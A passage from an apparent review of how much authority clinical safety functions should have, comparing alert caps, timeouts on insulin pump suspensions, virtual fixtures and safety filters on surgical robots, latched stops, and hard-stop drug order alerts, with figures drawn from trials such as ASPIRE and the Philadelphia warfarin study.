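Neither of these caps limits how often the module interrupts. A designer can set a maximum number of alerts, but the module will then fail to warn about some dangers.

Suppose a module checks 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are dangerous. It flags 90% of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the safe ones unflagged (its specificity). It therefore produces 18 true alerts and 98 false ones, and misses two dangerous decisions. Even with 90% sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one alert in six is correct, because safe decisions outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to 1.

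Now the hospital allows 50 alerts per 1,000 decisions. With the same module, it can meet that limit only by raising the trigger threshold, which removes false alerts and some true ones. Depending on the module, the new threshold might catch 15 of the dangerous decisions and wrongly flag 35 safe ones, which means the module raises 66 fewer alerts than before but misses three more dangerous decisions.

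The lower limit could still prevent more harm, because clinicians who see fewer alerts may take more of them seriously. They would have to heed true alerts more than a fifth more often than before (18/15 = 1.2). Xu and colleagues note that a technically correct guardrail can fail because of the burden of its alerts. They would also run the system silently at first, as the Boston hospital does with new alerts, and the record from that period could help a hospital choose the threshold.

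How the programmer writes the limit matters as much as the number. A crude version silences the module after its first 50 alerts. At the original threshold, the module would reach this limit after about 430 decisions and leave the remaining 570 unchecked. It would catch about eight of the 20 dangerous decisions, compared with 15 under the higher threshold. Showing only the 50 riskiest cases would be better, but the module would have to assess all 1,000 to identify them, and most patients can't wait that long.

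A fixed limit also doesn't adjust to how dangerous the day is. If 60 of the 1,000 decisions were dangerous instead of 20, the module with the higher threshold would produce about 79 alerts, 45 of them true. A strict limit of 50 would discard 29 alerts when clinicians most needed them. Mastari opposes a fixed rate for a similar reason, arguing that how often an AI refuses should depend on the task, the mix of patients and the available evidence. A hospital could treat 50 as a target for setting the threshold, and exempt the most severe warnings from any cut-off.

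Another approach is to filter the alerts before they reach anyone. Zabolotnii and colleagues, whose staged autonomy scheme limits what a clinical AI may do, also worry that a moderately capable language model will overwhelm human reviewers with false positives. They suggest having cheap models sort the incoming material, mid-tier models screen it broadly, and the most capable models examine only the ambiguous or risky cases, so that people see what is still unresolved or high-risk.

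They give no figures, but the earlier example shows what such a filter might achieve. If a second model reviews the 116 alerts, keeps 90% of the true ones and discards 70% of the false ones, about 46 alerts remain and 16 of them are true. That is slightly better than raising the threshold. The result depends on the second model making different mistakes from the first, because two models with the same weaknesses would miss the same patients. The extra review also takes time.

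### A limit on time

A time limit ends a pause after a period *T*, in case no human answers, and the designer has to choose what happens then.

If nobody has answered when the time limit *T* expires, the system can *proceed* with the original treatment, *hold* until someone answers, or take a *fallback action*, such as giving a reduced dose. If it holds, *T* barely limits the pause, which has the same effect as a veto while nobody is there to answer, although the system can still sound a louder alarm or call another doctor when *T* expires.

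What the system should do when a pause times out depends on whether harm grows faster from waiting or from proceeding. If a pump is delivering a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure, every minute of the pause is dangerous, and the system should soon proceed or fall back. If the module has paused a second dose of a sedative because the patient is hardly breathing, proceeding by default could kill the patient. Xu and colleagues want designers to write down these choices in advance, with a fallback path for each timeout.

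### The pump that stops and starts again

Insulin pumps have used a time limit in real patients for more than a decade. People with type 1 diabetes need a steady background supply of insulin, called basal insulin. Too much insulin makes their blood glucose fall, and a severe low (hypoglycaemia) can cause seizures or coma. With too little, glucose rises and the body produces acids called ketones, which in large amounts cause diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening condition. Stopping the pump protects against low glucose, but glucose rises too high if the pump is stopped for too long.

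Medtronic's MiniMed 530G was the first device sold in the United States that could stop insulin by itself when a sensor detected low glucose. According to the FDA's review of the device, *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2015), a sensor under the skin sends the pump a reading every five minutes. When the reading falls to a threshold the wearer has set between 60 and 90 mg/dL, the pump sounds an alarm and suspends insulin, and what happens next depends on the wearer.

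| Wearer's response | What the pump does | Earliest next suspension |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stops insulin for two hours, then resumes | Four hours after insulin resumes |
| Accepts the suspension | Stops insulin for up to two hours, then resumes | As little as five minutes after insulin resumes |
| Cancels the suspension | Continues insulin | 5 to 60 minutes later, as the wearer has set |

The pump therefore restarts basal insulin if the wearer has not responded after two hours, whatever the sensor shows, according to Medtronic's *How to* guide to the feature. The pump can stop the flow of insulin but cannot overrule the wearer, who can restart it at any time. MiniMed's *Reading your sensor graphs* gives the same two-hour pause and four-hour gap for an unanswered alarm on another model, the 630G. If the wearer clears the alarm during those four hours, the next suspension can come sooner.

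A person who sleeps through the alarm gets less protection than one who answers it. An unanswered alarm can stop insulin for at most two hours in every six, or a third of the time, while a wearer who keeps accepting suspensions can go without insulin for 120 minutes out of every 125, or 96% of the time. This is probably because a person who answers can also check their glucose with a finger-prick test, while nobody is checking the sleeper's. If the sensor is wrong, the four-hour gap between suspensions prevents the error from cutting off insulin all night. The FDA warns that repeated suspensions raise the risk of severe high glucose and possibly ketoacidosis, especially when the first one was a mistake.

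### What the ASPIRE In-Home trial found

Bergenstal, Klonoff and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-Based Insulin-Pump Interruption for Reduction of Hypoglycemia*, tested the feature in people's homes for three months. They recruited people aged 16 to 70 with type 1 diabetes who had at least two night-time lows during a run-in of two to four weeks. They randomly assigned 121 to a pump with automatic suspension and 126 to a pump with the same kind of sensor but no suspension. The first group had to keep the feature on between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Everyone knew which pump they had. Medtronic paid for the trial, and its staff helped collect and analyse the data.

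The main measure of benefit combined the depth and duration of each night-time glucose low. It was 37.5% lower with automatic suspension (980 against 1,568 mg/dL × minutes). Night-time lows were also 31.8% less frequent, at 1.5 a week per patient compared with 2.2. Glycated haemoglobin, which reflects average glucose over the longer term, barely changed in either group.

Four patients had a severe low that caused a seizure or coma or required medical help, and all four were in the group without suspension. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because if the feature made no difference, all four would still be in that group by chance about 7% of the time.

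Users could restart insulin before the two hours expired, and 43% of the night-time suspensions lasted less than five minutes. About a fifth ran for the full two hours. At the end of 1,438 of these full-length suspensions, 33.1% of glucose readings were still below 70 mg/dL, and the pump resumed insulin anyway. Two hours later, only 3.9% were below 70, but 26.0% were above 200, which is high. Two hours was therefore too short for some patients and possibly too long for others. Bergenstal and colleagues did not know whether the patients had eaten after insulin resumed, so the later highs may come from food as well as from the missing insulin.

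The FDA was more cautious. It accepted that the trial had met both its goals but concluded that it had not shown fewer, shorter or milder episodes of clinical hypoglycaemia, because the main measure came from sensor readings, not diagnoses. It also pointed to signs of the opposite harm, high blood sugar. At least a trace of ketones appeared in 5.2% of urine tests in the suspension group and 3.8% in the other group. Four episodes of severe high blood sugar occurred with the feature and two without it, although faults in the insulin tubing accounted for three of the four. No ketoacidosis was recorded in either group, but the researchers did not always do the blood tests needed to confirm it.

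Fifteen suspensions lasted longer than 122 minutes, which was outside the device's specification. Four of them, all in the same person, lasted between 4.7 and 6.8 hours. None caused a recorded injury, and Medtronic later fixed the fault. The software that enforces a time limit can fail, which is a good reason to give it a timer that doesn't depend on the module it restrains.

### How later pumps differ

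The next pumps acted earlier. According to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*, Medtronic's MiniMed 640G stops insulin when glucose is within 70 mg/dL of the wearer's low limit and the pump predicts that it will be within 20 mg/dL of that limit in 30 minutes. The cap on how long the pump can stop insulin remained much the same. Medtronic's *SmartGuard low management suspend quick reference* still gives a maximum of two hours, after which the feature is unavailable, usually for 30 minutes if the wearer has responded and for up to four hours otherwise.

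Acting on predictions prevents more lows, but it also withholds insulin from people whose glucose might not have gone low. *Combining continuous glucose monitoring and insulin pumps to automatically tune the basal insulin infusion in diabetes therapy* reviews a 42-night trial of a system that did this overnight. Among adults and older teenagers, glucose fell below 60 mg/dL on 21% of nights with the system and 33% without it. But they woke with glucose above 180 mg/dL after 27% of nights with the system and 21% without it. Among children aged 11 to 14, the figures for high morning glucose were 42% and 32%. Morning ketones did not rise significantly and nobody had a serious adverse event, so the benefit probably outweighed the harm, though an overcautious stop should be expected to cause extra high mornings like these.

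Most pumps now on sale adjust the flow of insulin instead of switching it on and off. The MiniMed 780G changes the basal dose every five minutes and adds correction doses when glucose is high, according to MiniMed's *SmartGuard™ technology*. If it predicts that the insulin for a meal could cause a low within four hours, it slightly reduces the dose. Insulet's Omnipod 5 also recalculates every five minutes and can increase, decrease or suspend insulin, according to Innolitics' *SmartAdjust technology* page. A module that can slightly reduce a dose does less harm when it is wrong than one that can only stop the dose, so gradual adjustment works somewhat like a cap on the score.

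The time limit has moved too. In these pumps it often restricts how long the automation may run without good data, and when it expires the pump takes a fallback action or returns control to the wearer. The Omnipod 5 gives only basal insulin when it loses its sensor. The MiniMed 770G leaves its automatic mode after 90 minutes in a state called Safe Basal, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard™ feature* lists a four-hour limit on how long the 780G can use past insulin deliveries instead of sensor readings.

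The Omnipod 5 may also limit how long its automation can pause insulin or deliver it at the maximum rate. In *Omnipod 5 alarm*, a thread on a diabetes forum, a parent quotes an alert announcing a switch to the limited mode because insulin had "either been paused too long or at maximum delivery too long." The parent was getting the alert every hour and could not see why, since the child's glucose had been in range all day. One forum post is weak evidence about the device, but it illustrates how a time limit can itself cause alerts that users can't explain.

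### False data that keeps the module triggered

The Thurzos describe an attack that alters sensor readings. The FDA's summary covers an accidental version, in which a sensor error makes the pump suspend insulin although the wearer's glucose is normal. The pump's rule reacts to a false reading in the same way whether a bad sensor or a hostile person caused it, so it is possible to work out how much damage each limit would allow.

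Suppose someone makes the 530G's sensor report a glucose of 40 mg/dL all day. If the wearer never answers the alarm, the pump withholds insulin for two hours in every six, or eight hours a day, which is harmful but leaves two-thirds of the basal supply. If the wearer believes the readings and accepts every suspension, the pump can withhold insulin for about 23 hours a day. The two-hour limit applies in both cases, so almost all the protection comes from the four-hour gap between suspensions in the first case. A designer who is worried about false triggering should therefore limit the total time a module can block treatment, as well as the length of each pause.

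An attacker could exploit the gap by triggering one false suspension, after which an unattended pump would not react to a real low for four hours.

A limit on the number of alerts works even worse. It spares the staff some false alarms, but if the limit is fifty, an attacker who triggers fifty false alarms has in effect switched the module off, because it then stays silent about real dangers too.

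A score cap is more robust to false data. An action that leads by more than *c* remains the recommendation however high the false data push the penalty, so only close decisions change. But this assumes that the false data reach only the safety module. The decision system usually reads the same sensors, and if the false data also distort *V*, the cap does not limit that part of the error.

When a clinician or patient is present, the response limit contains the damage best, because a module that can only warn them cannot withhold treatment, however long someone keeps it triggered. The limit doesn't stop a person from believing the warning, as with the wearer who accepts every suspension. That person needs a second measurement from a different source. The FDA's instructions for the 530G require wearers to base treatment changes on a finger-prick test, not on the sensor. When the module controls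 a machine and nobody is watching, a warning protects no one, so the limit on total blocking time has to contain the damage.

Logs can help someone notice the attack, but reacting to them automatically could make it worse. In the software layer that Xu and colleagues propose, an AI tool can be restricted or suspended after repeated overrides. If a hospital applied that rule to the safety module itself, an attacker could get the module turned off by causing enough false alarms for clinicians to override. A person should check the sensor before the hospital turns the module off.

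## Limits on safety functions in surgical robots

A surgeon who operates through a robot may have less freedom than the wearer of an insulin pump, who can restart the pump after it stops, because the software between the surgeon's hand and the instrument can resist, change or block a movement.

Surgical robots usually constrain the instrument with a virtual fixture (also called an active constraint), a software boundary that the robot enforces as the instrument moves. *Cutaneous Force Feedback as a Sensory Subtraction Technique in Haptics* (2011) describes two uses. A guiding fixture damps movement in certain directions to keep the surgeon close to the plan. A forbidden-region fixture tries to keep the instrument out of tissue it must not touch, such as a blood vessel next to a tumour.

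### Boundaries that push back

A rigid boundary is a veto on movement. A compliant one pushes back like a spring, and a designer can cap the push. If *d* is how far the instrument has gone past the boundary, *k* the stiffness and *F*max the ceiling, then

resistance = min(*k* × *d*, *F*max).

If the stiffness is 2 newtons per millimetre and the force is capped at 6 newtons, roughly the weight of a 600-gram object, the surgeon feels 2 newtons of resistance at 1 mm and 6 newtons at 3 mm. Beyond 3 mm the resistance stops growing, so a surgeon who pushes harder gets through. The formula has the same form as the capped penalty on a treatment's score.

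A stiffer boundary builds resistance over a shorter distance but takes no more force to pass, because the ceiling is the same. At 12 newtons per millimetre, the surgeon meets the full 6 newtons after half a millimetre, so the boundary feels much more like a wall. A softer boundary has to sit further from the vessel. At 2 newtons per millimetre, a surgeon who leans on it with 4 newtons comes to rest 2 millimetres inside, and full resistance comes only at 3 millimetres. The designer therefore needs to draw this boundary about 3 millimetres from the vessel if the surgeon is to meet full resistance before contact.

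Because the ceiling responds only to force, a slip that presses with 8 newtons passes the boundary just as a deliberate push does. The resistance stays at 6 newtons beyond the ceiling. If it dropped to zero, the surgeon's hand would lurch forward into the tissue.

Existing surgical robots include both nearly rigid and compliant limits on the surgeon's movements. *Robot Autonomy for Surgery* (Yip and Das, 2017) describes the MAKO system for bone surgery, in which the surgeon moves a milling tool freely until it reaches a virtual fixture, a nearly rigid boundary that confines it to a planned volume. The Steady Hand robot, developed at Johns Hopkins University for work such as eye surgery, is compliant. The surgeon makes every movement, and the robot adds a counterforce proportional to the force it senses at the tip of the tool.

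A rigid boundary is only as accurate as the map used to place it. MAKO uses scans made before the operation, which is reasonable because bone keeps its shape. Yip and Das write that such plans fit the patient "without fail", which seems optimistic, since the robot still has to locate the bone correctly. Brain tissue shifts during surgery, and even with the rigid skull as a reference, the NeuroMate robot had an error of up to 2 mm when it worked without a head frame. A boundary misplaced by 2 mm may let the tool 2 mm into tissue it should protect, however stiff the boundary is, or it may close off 2 mm of tumour. In the second case, a surgeon who sees the mistake can push through a compliant boundary but not a rigid one.

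Published accuracy results mostly measure geometry. Yip and Das report trials in which ROBODOC, a robot that mills bone by itself under supervision, cut cavities that were smoother and closer to the plan than those made by hand. *Virtual Fixture Assistance for Suturing in Robot-Aided Pediatric Endoscopic Surgery* (2019) reports that an earlier way of writing the constraints let an instrument stray 5.27 mm from the plane, so the software's veto did not fully block the movement it was meant to prevent. Neither result measures injuries to patients.

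### Holding back the hand or the instrument

When the surgeon and the robot hold the same tool, as with MAKO, the robot's motors have to overpower the surgeon's arm to enforce a boundary, so even a "rigid" boundary gives way if the surgeon pushes harder than the motors can resist. With a teleoperated robot, the surgeon sits at a console and only software links the surgeon's hand to the instrument, so the robot can keep the instrument still however hard the surgeon pushes.

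The suturing system enforces its constraints on the arms at the patient's side and adds resistance at the surgeon's controls to make the surgeon aware of the limit. The resistance is therefore a warning, while the veto acts on the arms. Capping the force at the controls would give the surgeon no more control over the instrument, because the surgeon's hand would move and the instrument would not. The cap has to apply wherever the software makes its final decision about the instrument.

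### The safety filter

That decision often takes the form of a safety filter. The surgeon commands a motion *u*s, and the robot carries out the motion *u* that is as close as possible to *u*s while staying within the safe region:

minimise ‖*u* − *u*s‖, subject to *u* being safe.

*Anatomical Mesh-Based Virtual Fixtures for Surgical Robots* (2020) expresses virtual fixtures in this form. A flat boundary that the tool must not cross becomes a linear inequality, and the robot solves the problem again for each small step. The filter leaves a safe command from the surgeon unchanged. If a command would take the tool across the boundary, the filter removes the part that would cross and keeps any movement along the boundary.

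This protection can make the robot follow the surgeon's commands less closely. *Active Constraints using Vector Field Inequalities for Surgical Robots* (2018) simulated the same path five times with different sets of constraints. With no constraints, the robot followed the path closely, but the instrument shafts collided and the moving tool hit the edges of the workspace. With all of them, the robot avoided collisions but departed from the path. One partial set also made the robot vibrate slightly near the end.

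The optimisation as written puts no limit on how much the filter may change. A designer could add one:

‖*u* − *u*s‖ ≤ *δ*.

The filter can then correct each step by at most *δ*, so the safety guarantee holds only while the correction needed is no larger than *δ*. If a larger correction is needed, no motion satisfies both the cap and the safety condition. The programmer has to decide whether to let the filter exceed *δ*, which would then not be a real cap, or to enforce *δ* and risk the instrument crossing the boundary.

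Suppose the instrument is 1 mm from the boundary and the surgeon commands a 3 mm step towards it. The filter needs to remove 2 mm, but with *δ* at 1.5 mm it removes only 1.5 mm, so the instrument ends up 0.5 mm past the boundary. A second 3 mm command takes it to 2 mm past. If the surgeon instead advances in 1 mm steps, the filter never has to remove more than 1 mm, and it holds the instrument at the boundary indefinitely.

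The capped filter gives way to fast movements and blocks slow ones, which is close to the opposite of what a surgeon needs, because a slip is fast and a considered cut is slow. A force ceiling avoids this problem because a slow, steady push can exceed 6 newtons. A separate control that switches the boundary off, such as a pedal, would also be better than a small *δ*, because the surgeon would have to use it deliberately.

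### Levels of autonomy

Who a safety function needs to protect, and from what, depends on whether the surgeon or the robot is moving the instrument. Yip and Das divide surgical robots into four levels, and the last column of the table follows from their definitions.

| Level | Who moves the instrument | Examples | Who can interrupt whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | The surgeon, through the robot | da Vinci | The surgeon stops by no longer moving; the robot obeys |
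| Shared control | Both | MAKO, Steady Hand | The robot can resist or block the surgeon, who can let go |
| Supervised autonomy | The robot, under a surgeon's supervision | ROBODOC, CyberKnife (radiotherapy) | The surgeon can stop the robot |
| Full autonomy | The robot | None in 2017 | The surgeon has no role during the operation |

The software has the most power over the surgeon under shared control, which is well below the robot's highest level of autonomy. Under supervised autonomy, the surgeon no longer makes any movements that the robot could restrain.

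Researchers also use a numbered scale that runs from no autonomy to full autonomy, but they disagree about how to apply it. *A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons* puts commercial robots for keyhole surgery at level 1, robot assistance, and prototypes at level 2, where the robot performs single tasks. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* puts most commercial systems at level 0. The disagreement is probably over whether aids such as tremor filtering count as assistance. The scale measures how much the robot does alone, not whether the robot or the surgeon has the final say when they conflict.

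"Override" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean that the surgeon may stop the robot, or that the surgeon may proceed despite a warning or veto from the robot. In *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery*, a perspective with no experiment, Wang, Bai and Ren (2026) describe an AI copilot at levels 2 to 3. It suggests options, monitors the tissue and makes small movements within pre-approved limits, while the surgeon chooses the task and can override it at any time. They do not say whether an override also lifts the safety constraints on the instrument.

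*Human-Supervised AI-Driven Smart Actuator System for Minimally Invasive Surgical Robotics* (Saxena and Saxena, 2025), a preprint, proposes a design that combines safety filters that block unsafe actions with an "immediate veto" for the surgeon. The AI may carry out a subtask only while the surgeon holds down a pedal. These safeguards are compatible because each of them stops the AI. A veto over the AI does not help in the harder case, where the surgeon wants to cut where the filter forbids it. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026) warns that decisions made by AI could leave a surgical team confused about who is in charge, and an ambiguous override button would add to that confusion.

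### Eight gallbladders and four rabbits

The best-known recent experiment with an autonomous surgical robot is *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The robot performed part of a gallbladder removal on eight pig gallbladders it had not encountered in training, and it succeeded on all eight without human intervention.

The system has two parts. A high-level model takes images from the camera inside the surgical field and gives an instruction in plain language, either the next task or a correction such as moving the left gripper closer. A low-level model turns the instruction into movement. The team trained both on about 18,000 demonstrations, some beginning with a deliberate mistake, such as a missed grasp, so the robot could learn to recover. A video on the *SRT-H* project page shows the clip applier heading for two tubes at once until the high-level model redirects it to one.

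These corrections perform some of a safety module's functions, but they come from the same system that made the mistake. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, the high-level model correctly determined whether a correction was needed 95% of the time and chose the right one of 18 corrections 70% of the time. Both models rely on the same internal camera, so blood on the lens could cause errors in both at once.

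"Without human intervention" also needs some qualification. The robot did only the clipping and cutting, in 17 steps, and it paused for people to load clips and change tools. The organs came from dead animals, so there was no bleeding or movement from breathing. In a preliminary comparison, the robot was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon. Eight successes also don't establish a low failure rate, because a robot that failed in 31% of operations would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

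Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a surgeon would supervise such a robot and could always stop it and finish by hand. He told Courthouse News that the surgeon can read or listen to what the robot is about to do, which should help because a warning is more useful before a cut than during it. But nobody had to take over in the eight operations, so they provide no evidence about how well a takeover would go.

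In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) moved on to testing their robot in live rabbits. It removed the appendix from three of four, with 15 to 34 seconds of autonomous movement each. The surgeon placed the instruments, pressed a key to tell the robot which phase the operation had reached, and could take back control at any moment. All four rabbits survived the week of observation.

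The robot's cutting instrument used an electric current, and the software required five conditions before it would switch the current on:

- the AI's request was strong enough
- it had made the request twice in a row
- the jaws of the instrument were closed
- the system was armed
- a human operator's safety switch allowed it

Any one of these could veto the AI. In tests before surgery, the team would accept the AI if it missed up to 30% of the moments when it should fire, but not if it fired wrongly more than 5% of the time. The stricter limit on wrong firing makes sense here because a surgeon can still make a burn the AI missed but cannot undo a wrong one.

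In simulation, the team counted how often the instrument strained too far from its entry point in the body. They noticed that an AI that does nothing never breaks this limit, so they did not choose a version on caution alone. One cautious version broke the limit in 6% of runs but completed the approach to the appendix in only 44%. They chose a version that broke it in 19% and completed the approach in 81%. With 16 runs of each, the difference in violations could easily be due to chance. On the live rabbits, the robot was to abort if the error passed 5 mm, and under AI control the error never exceeded 0.84 mm. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a human was steering the robot, when the abort rule did not apply.

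### A stop that stays on

Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RoboAssist*, give a safety module stronger powers, over a robot with a humbler job. Their humanoid fetches supplies and hands them to a surgeon in simulated operations. It has three layers of protection:

1. As the robot walks towards the protected area around the surgeon, the software slows it down, and at the boundary it stops.
2. During a handover, an AI model watches the camera images and makes the robot back away if someone comes unexpectedly close. The handover resumes once the model classifies the situation as safe.
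3. A separate supervisor monitors forces and joint movements. If it detects something abnormal, it stops the robot and overrides the other two layers.

The supervisor's stop is latched. It turns on when a detector reports a fault, and turns off only when someone sends a recovery signal while no fault is being reported. Even a brief collision therefore stops the robot until a person releases it. The insulin pump, by contrast, restarts by itself if nobody answers.

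Under this formula, the recovery signal has no effect while *e* remains 1. A person can end a stop once its cause has passed, but the supervisor has a true veto as long as the detector reports a fault, even if the sensor is broken.

This is a sensible choice for a robot that carries gauze, because a nurse can carry the gauze instead. The supervisor also helped when the cameras could not detect the hazard. The robot responded protectively in all five such trials, compared with 40% when Jia and colleagues switched the supervisor off. The force sensors triggered a response in about 20 milliseconds, while the AI analyzing the images took 4.8 seconds, which is a long time for a person standing next to a moving arm. The comparison is rough because the two times were measured from different triggers.

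### When stopping is dangerous

The same latch could injure the patient if the robot is holding a blood vessel. Wang and colleagues mention two emergencies that call for immediate action: sudden bleeding, where someone has to find and seal the source, and tissue that tears or slips out of the grip. Both get worse while the robot is motionless.

"Stop" can also mean several different actions. A robot can freeze its arms, let go, withdraw or switch off the current, and the best choice depends on what it was doing. The table describes the mechanics and is not a record of accidents.

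| Moment | What happens if the arms simply freeze | Safer fallback action |
|---|---|---|
| Before the instruments touch tissue | A delay | Stay still and hand over to the surgeon |
| While the current is on | The tip goes on burning the tissue | Switch off the current, then hold still |
| A clamp half closed on a vessel | The vessel can leak, or tear as the patient breathes | Keep the present grip, follow the tissue gently and let the surgeon close or open the clamp |
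| A vessel bleeding | Blood loss continues and hides the source | Keep any pressure already on the vessel and give the surgeon control of the other instruments |

In gallbladder surgery, the surgeon clips the duct and the artery before cutting them. A pause after the clips are on and before the cut is fairly safe, but a pause when the artery is cut and a clip is slipping is an emergency. Designers could mark the safe stopping points in advance and have the robot continue to the next one before it stops, unless the fault makes that impossible, as a fault in the arm itself might.

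To choose between these actions, the software has to know which phase the operation is in. Yee and colleagues built a model to recognise the phase from video, but on the live rabbits it agreed with the surgeon only 24.6% of the time, so the surgeon supplied the phase by keypress. A fallback action chosen by that model would usually have been wrong. Until recognition improves, the surgeon's setting is a better guide.

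In the fourth rabbit, the safety stop worked as it should. One of the robot's arms began in an awkward position, and the controller that enforces its joint limits aborted before the AI had moved anything. The surgeon completed the operation by hand. But this was the easiest moment to stop, because the AI had not yet started and the surgeon, who had just placed the instruments, was ready to continue. Taking over in the middle of a cut would be harder, because the surgeon would have only seconds to work out what the robot was holding and why it had stopped.

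Surgical robots are sometimes interrupted mid-operation. UC San Diego reports that surgeons who removed a gallbladder with a remote-controlled humanoid had to recalibrate their robots several times during surgery. A team that expects interruptions needs manual instruments within reach and someone at the table who can use them. It also needs a way to move a stopped arm by hand, open its jaws and take it out of the patient while the fault is still present. A latch like RoboAssist's would have to allow this while blocking every command from the AI.

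## Warnings compared with hard stops for drug orders and infusions

The best direct tests of how much power a warning should have come from ordinary hospital software, and most don't involve AI. The software follows fixed rules, such as warning a doctor who orders a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. A hospital can deliver the same warning as a passive notice, a soft stop or a hard stop, so researchers can vary the warning's power while the danger stays the same. An AI's warnings may be less predictable, but clinicians still have to comply with them, override them or work around them.

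### The Philadelphia trial

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran the best-known test in two Philadelphia hospitals from August 2006 to February 2007 and published the results in 2010. The test concerned warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom considered this one of the very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter.

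The researchers randomly divided 1,981 resident physicians and nurse practitioners into two groups. In the first group, a clinician who ordered both drugs together, or one for a patient already on the other, saw a window stating that the system could not process the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the clinician could bypass it only by entering in the order that the antibiotic was for preventing *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weakened immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. The researchers called this a "nearly hard stop" and deliberately made it inconvenient to bypass.

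Clinicians in the first group had to phone the pharmacist. The second group kept the hospitals' usual arrangement, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber to warn of the danger. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) describes this as a less stringent warning, but it came by phone rather than as a soft stop on the screen.

The stop changed far more orders. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes of the alert. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the group with the stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group.

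The university's ethics board at first refused to allow the trial because it thought the stop would so obviously work that withholding it from the second group would be unethical. It eventually agreed on condition that someone monitored the patients. The monitoring showed that the stop had delayed treatment for four patients in the first group, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, and Strom thought the clinicians had probably got distracted before they phoned the pharmacy. The board ended the trial about a month early.

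### One delay for every 21 changed orders

At the control group's rate, about 26 of the first group's 194 alerts would have led to the desired response (194 × 0.135). Instead, 111 did, so the hard stop changed about 85 more orders than the control rate predicts. There were four delays, or one for every 21 extra changed orders. With so few delays, chance alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from one delay per 8 extra changed orders to one per 78.

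Most changed orders don't prevent an injury, because most patients who take both drugs don't have a serious bleed. Suppose the combination causes one extra serious bleed in every 100 patients. Changing 85 orders would then prevent about one bleed, in exchange for four delays. If it causes one in every 20, the changes would prevent about four bleeds. These risks are invented, and the real benefit would also depend on what the clinicians prescribed instead.

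Some of the orders should not have changed. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 of its patients a year receive both drugs, and that the combination is sometimes the right treatment, for instance in people with HIV.

The ten-minute measure makes the stop look better than it was. By the trial's definition, a doctor who meant to phone the pharmacy, forgot, and left the patient without the antibiotic for three days gave a desired response, because the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. The measure may also understate the effect of the pharmacists' calls, since a doctor who cancelled an order after a pharmacist called half an hour later would have missed the cut-off.

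Accounts differ on whether the four patients came to harm. Penn Medicine reports that none did. Strom, however, told HealthExec that the intervention "later caused harm", and a copy of the trial's registry entry, *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, gives "four adverse events encountered" as the reason for stopping the trial. The accounts may differ partly over what counts as harm, because a patient can go without a necessary drug for three days and still recover.

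David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital, who wrote an editorial on the trial, was most concerned about the delay in giving the antibiotic, which is the best drug for some serious infections. According to International Business Times, he thought the delay put these patients at greater risk than the combination would have. If he was right, the stop increased their overall risk, even if they all recovered.

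### Why the override did not prevent the delays

The stop had an override from the start, so it would have satisfied the Thurzos' upper bound. The four patients still went without treatment because the override worked only if a busy clinician remembered to use it.

A suspended insulin pump restarts by itself, but the blocked drug order stayed blocked until someone acted on it. A safer version might have alerted the pharmacist automatically, or kept the order on the doctor's task list with a louder reminder every hour. Either way, getting a decision would not have depended on the doctor remembering the order.

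Strom suggested that a simpler process might reduce the delays. It probably would, but it would probably also have changed fewer orders, because the inconvenience was part of what discouraged clinicians from ordering the combination. Strom thought hospitals should use hard stops very sparingly, where there is no alternative, such as when a clinician orders isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Exceptions are much harder to imagine in that case than in the warfarin case.

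### An alert that requires only a response

The same group also tested a milder design in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). They randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts about prescribing warfarin with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen. Some clinicians saw the commercial system's passive alert. The others saw a customised alert that required a response, which makes it a soft stop. The trial ran for more than 16 months.

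| | Warfarin and the antibiotic | Warfarin and anti-inflammatories |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger alert | Blocks the order until the clinician phones the pharmacist or enters the exempt diagnosis | Requires the clinician to respond |
| Comparison | Pharmacist phones the clinician | Passive alert |
| Desired response to the stronger alert | 111 of 194 (57.2%) | 114 of 464 (25%) |
| Desired response in the comparison group | 20 of 148 (13.5%) | 154 of 560 (28%) |

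Requiring clinicians to respond to the customised alert had no measurable benefit. Those who had to respond were slightly less likely to drop the order than those who could ignore the alert. After adjustment, the odds of inappropriate ordering were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). This result is compatible with a modest benefit or a doubling of the odds of inappropriate ordering, but it gives no reason to expect an effect as large as that of the Philadelphia stop.

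The alert failed even though the combination can be harmful. *Does coprescribing nonsteroidal anti‐inflammatory drugs and oral anticoagulants increase the risk* compared 3,177 British patients who took an anticoagulant alone with 3,177 similar patients who were also prescribed an anti-inflammatory. The second group had major bleeds at 2.77 times the rate of the first. Although the researchers matched the patients, other differences between the groups may explain some of the gap.

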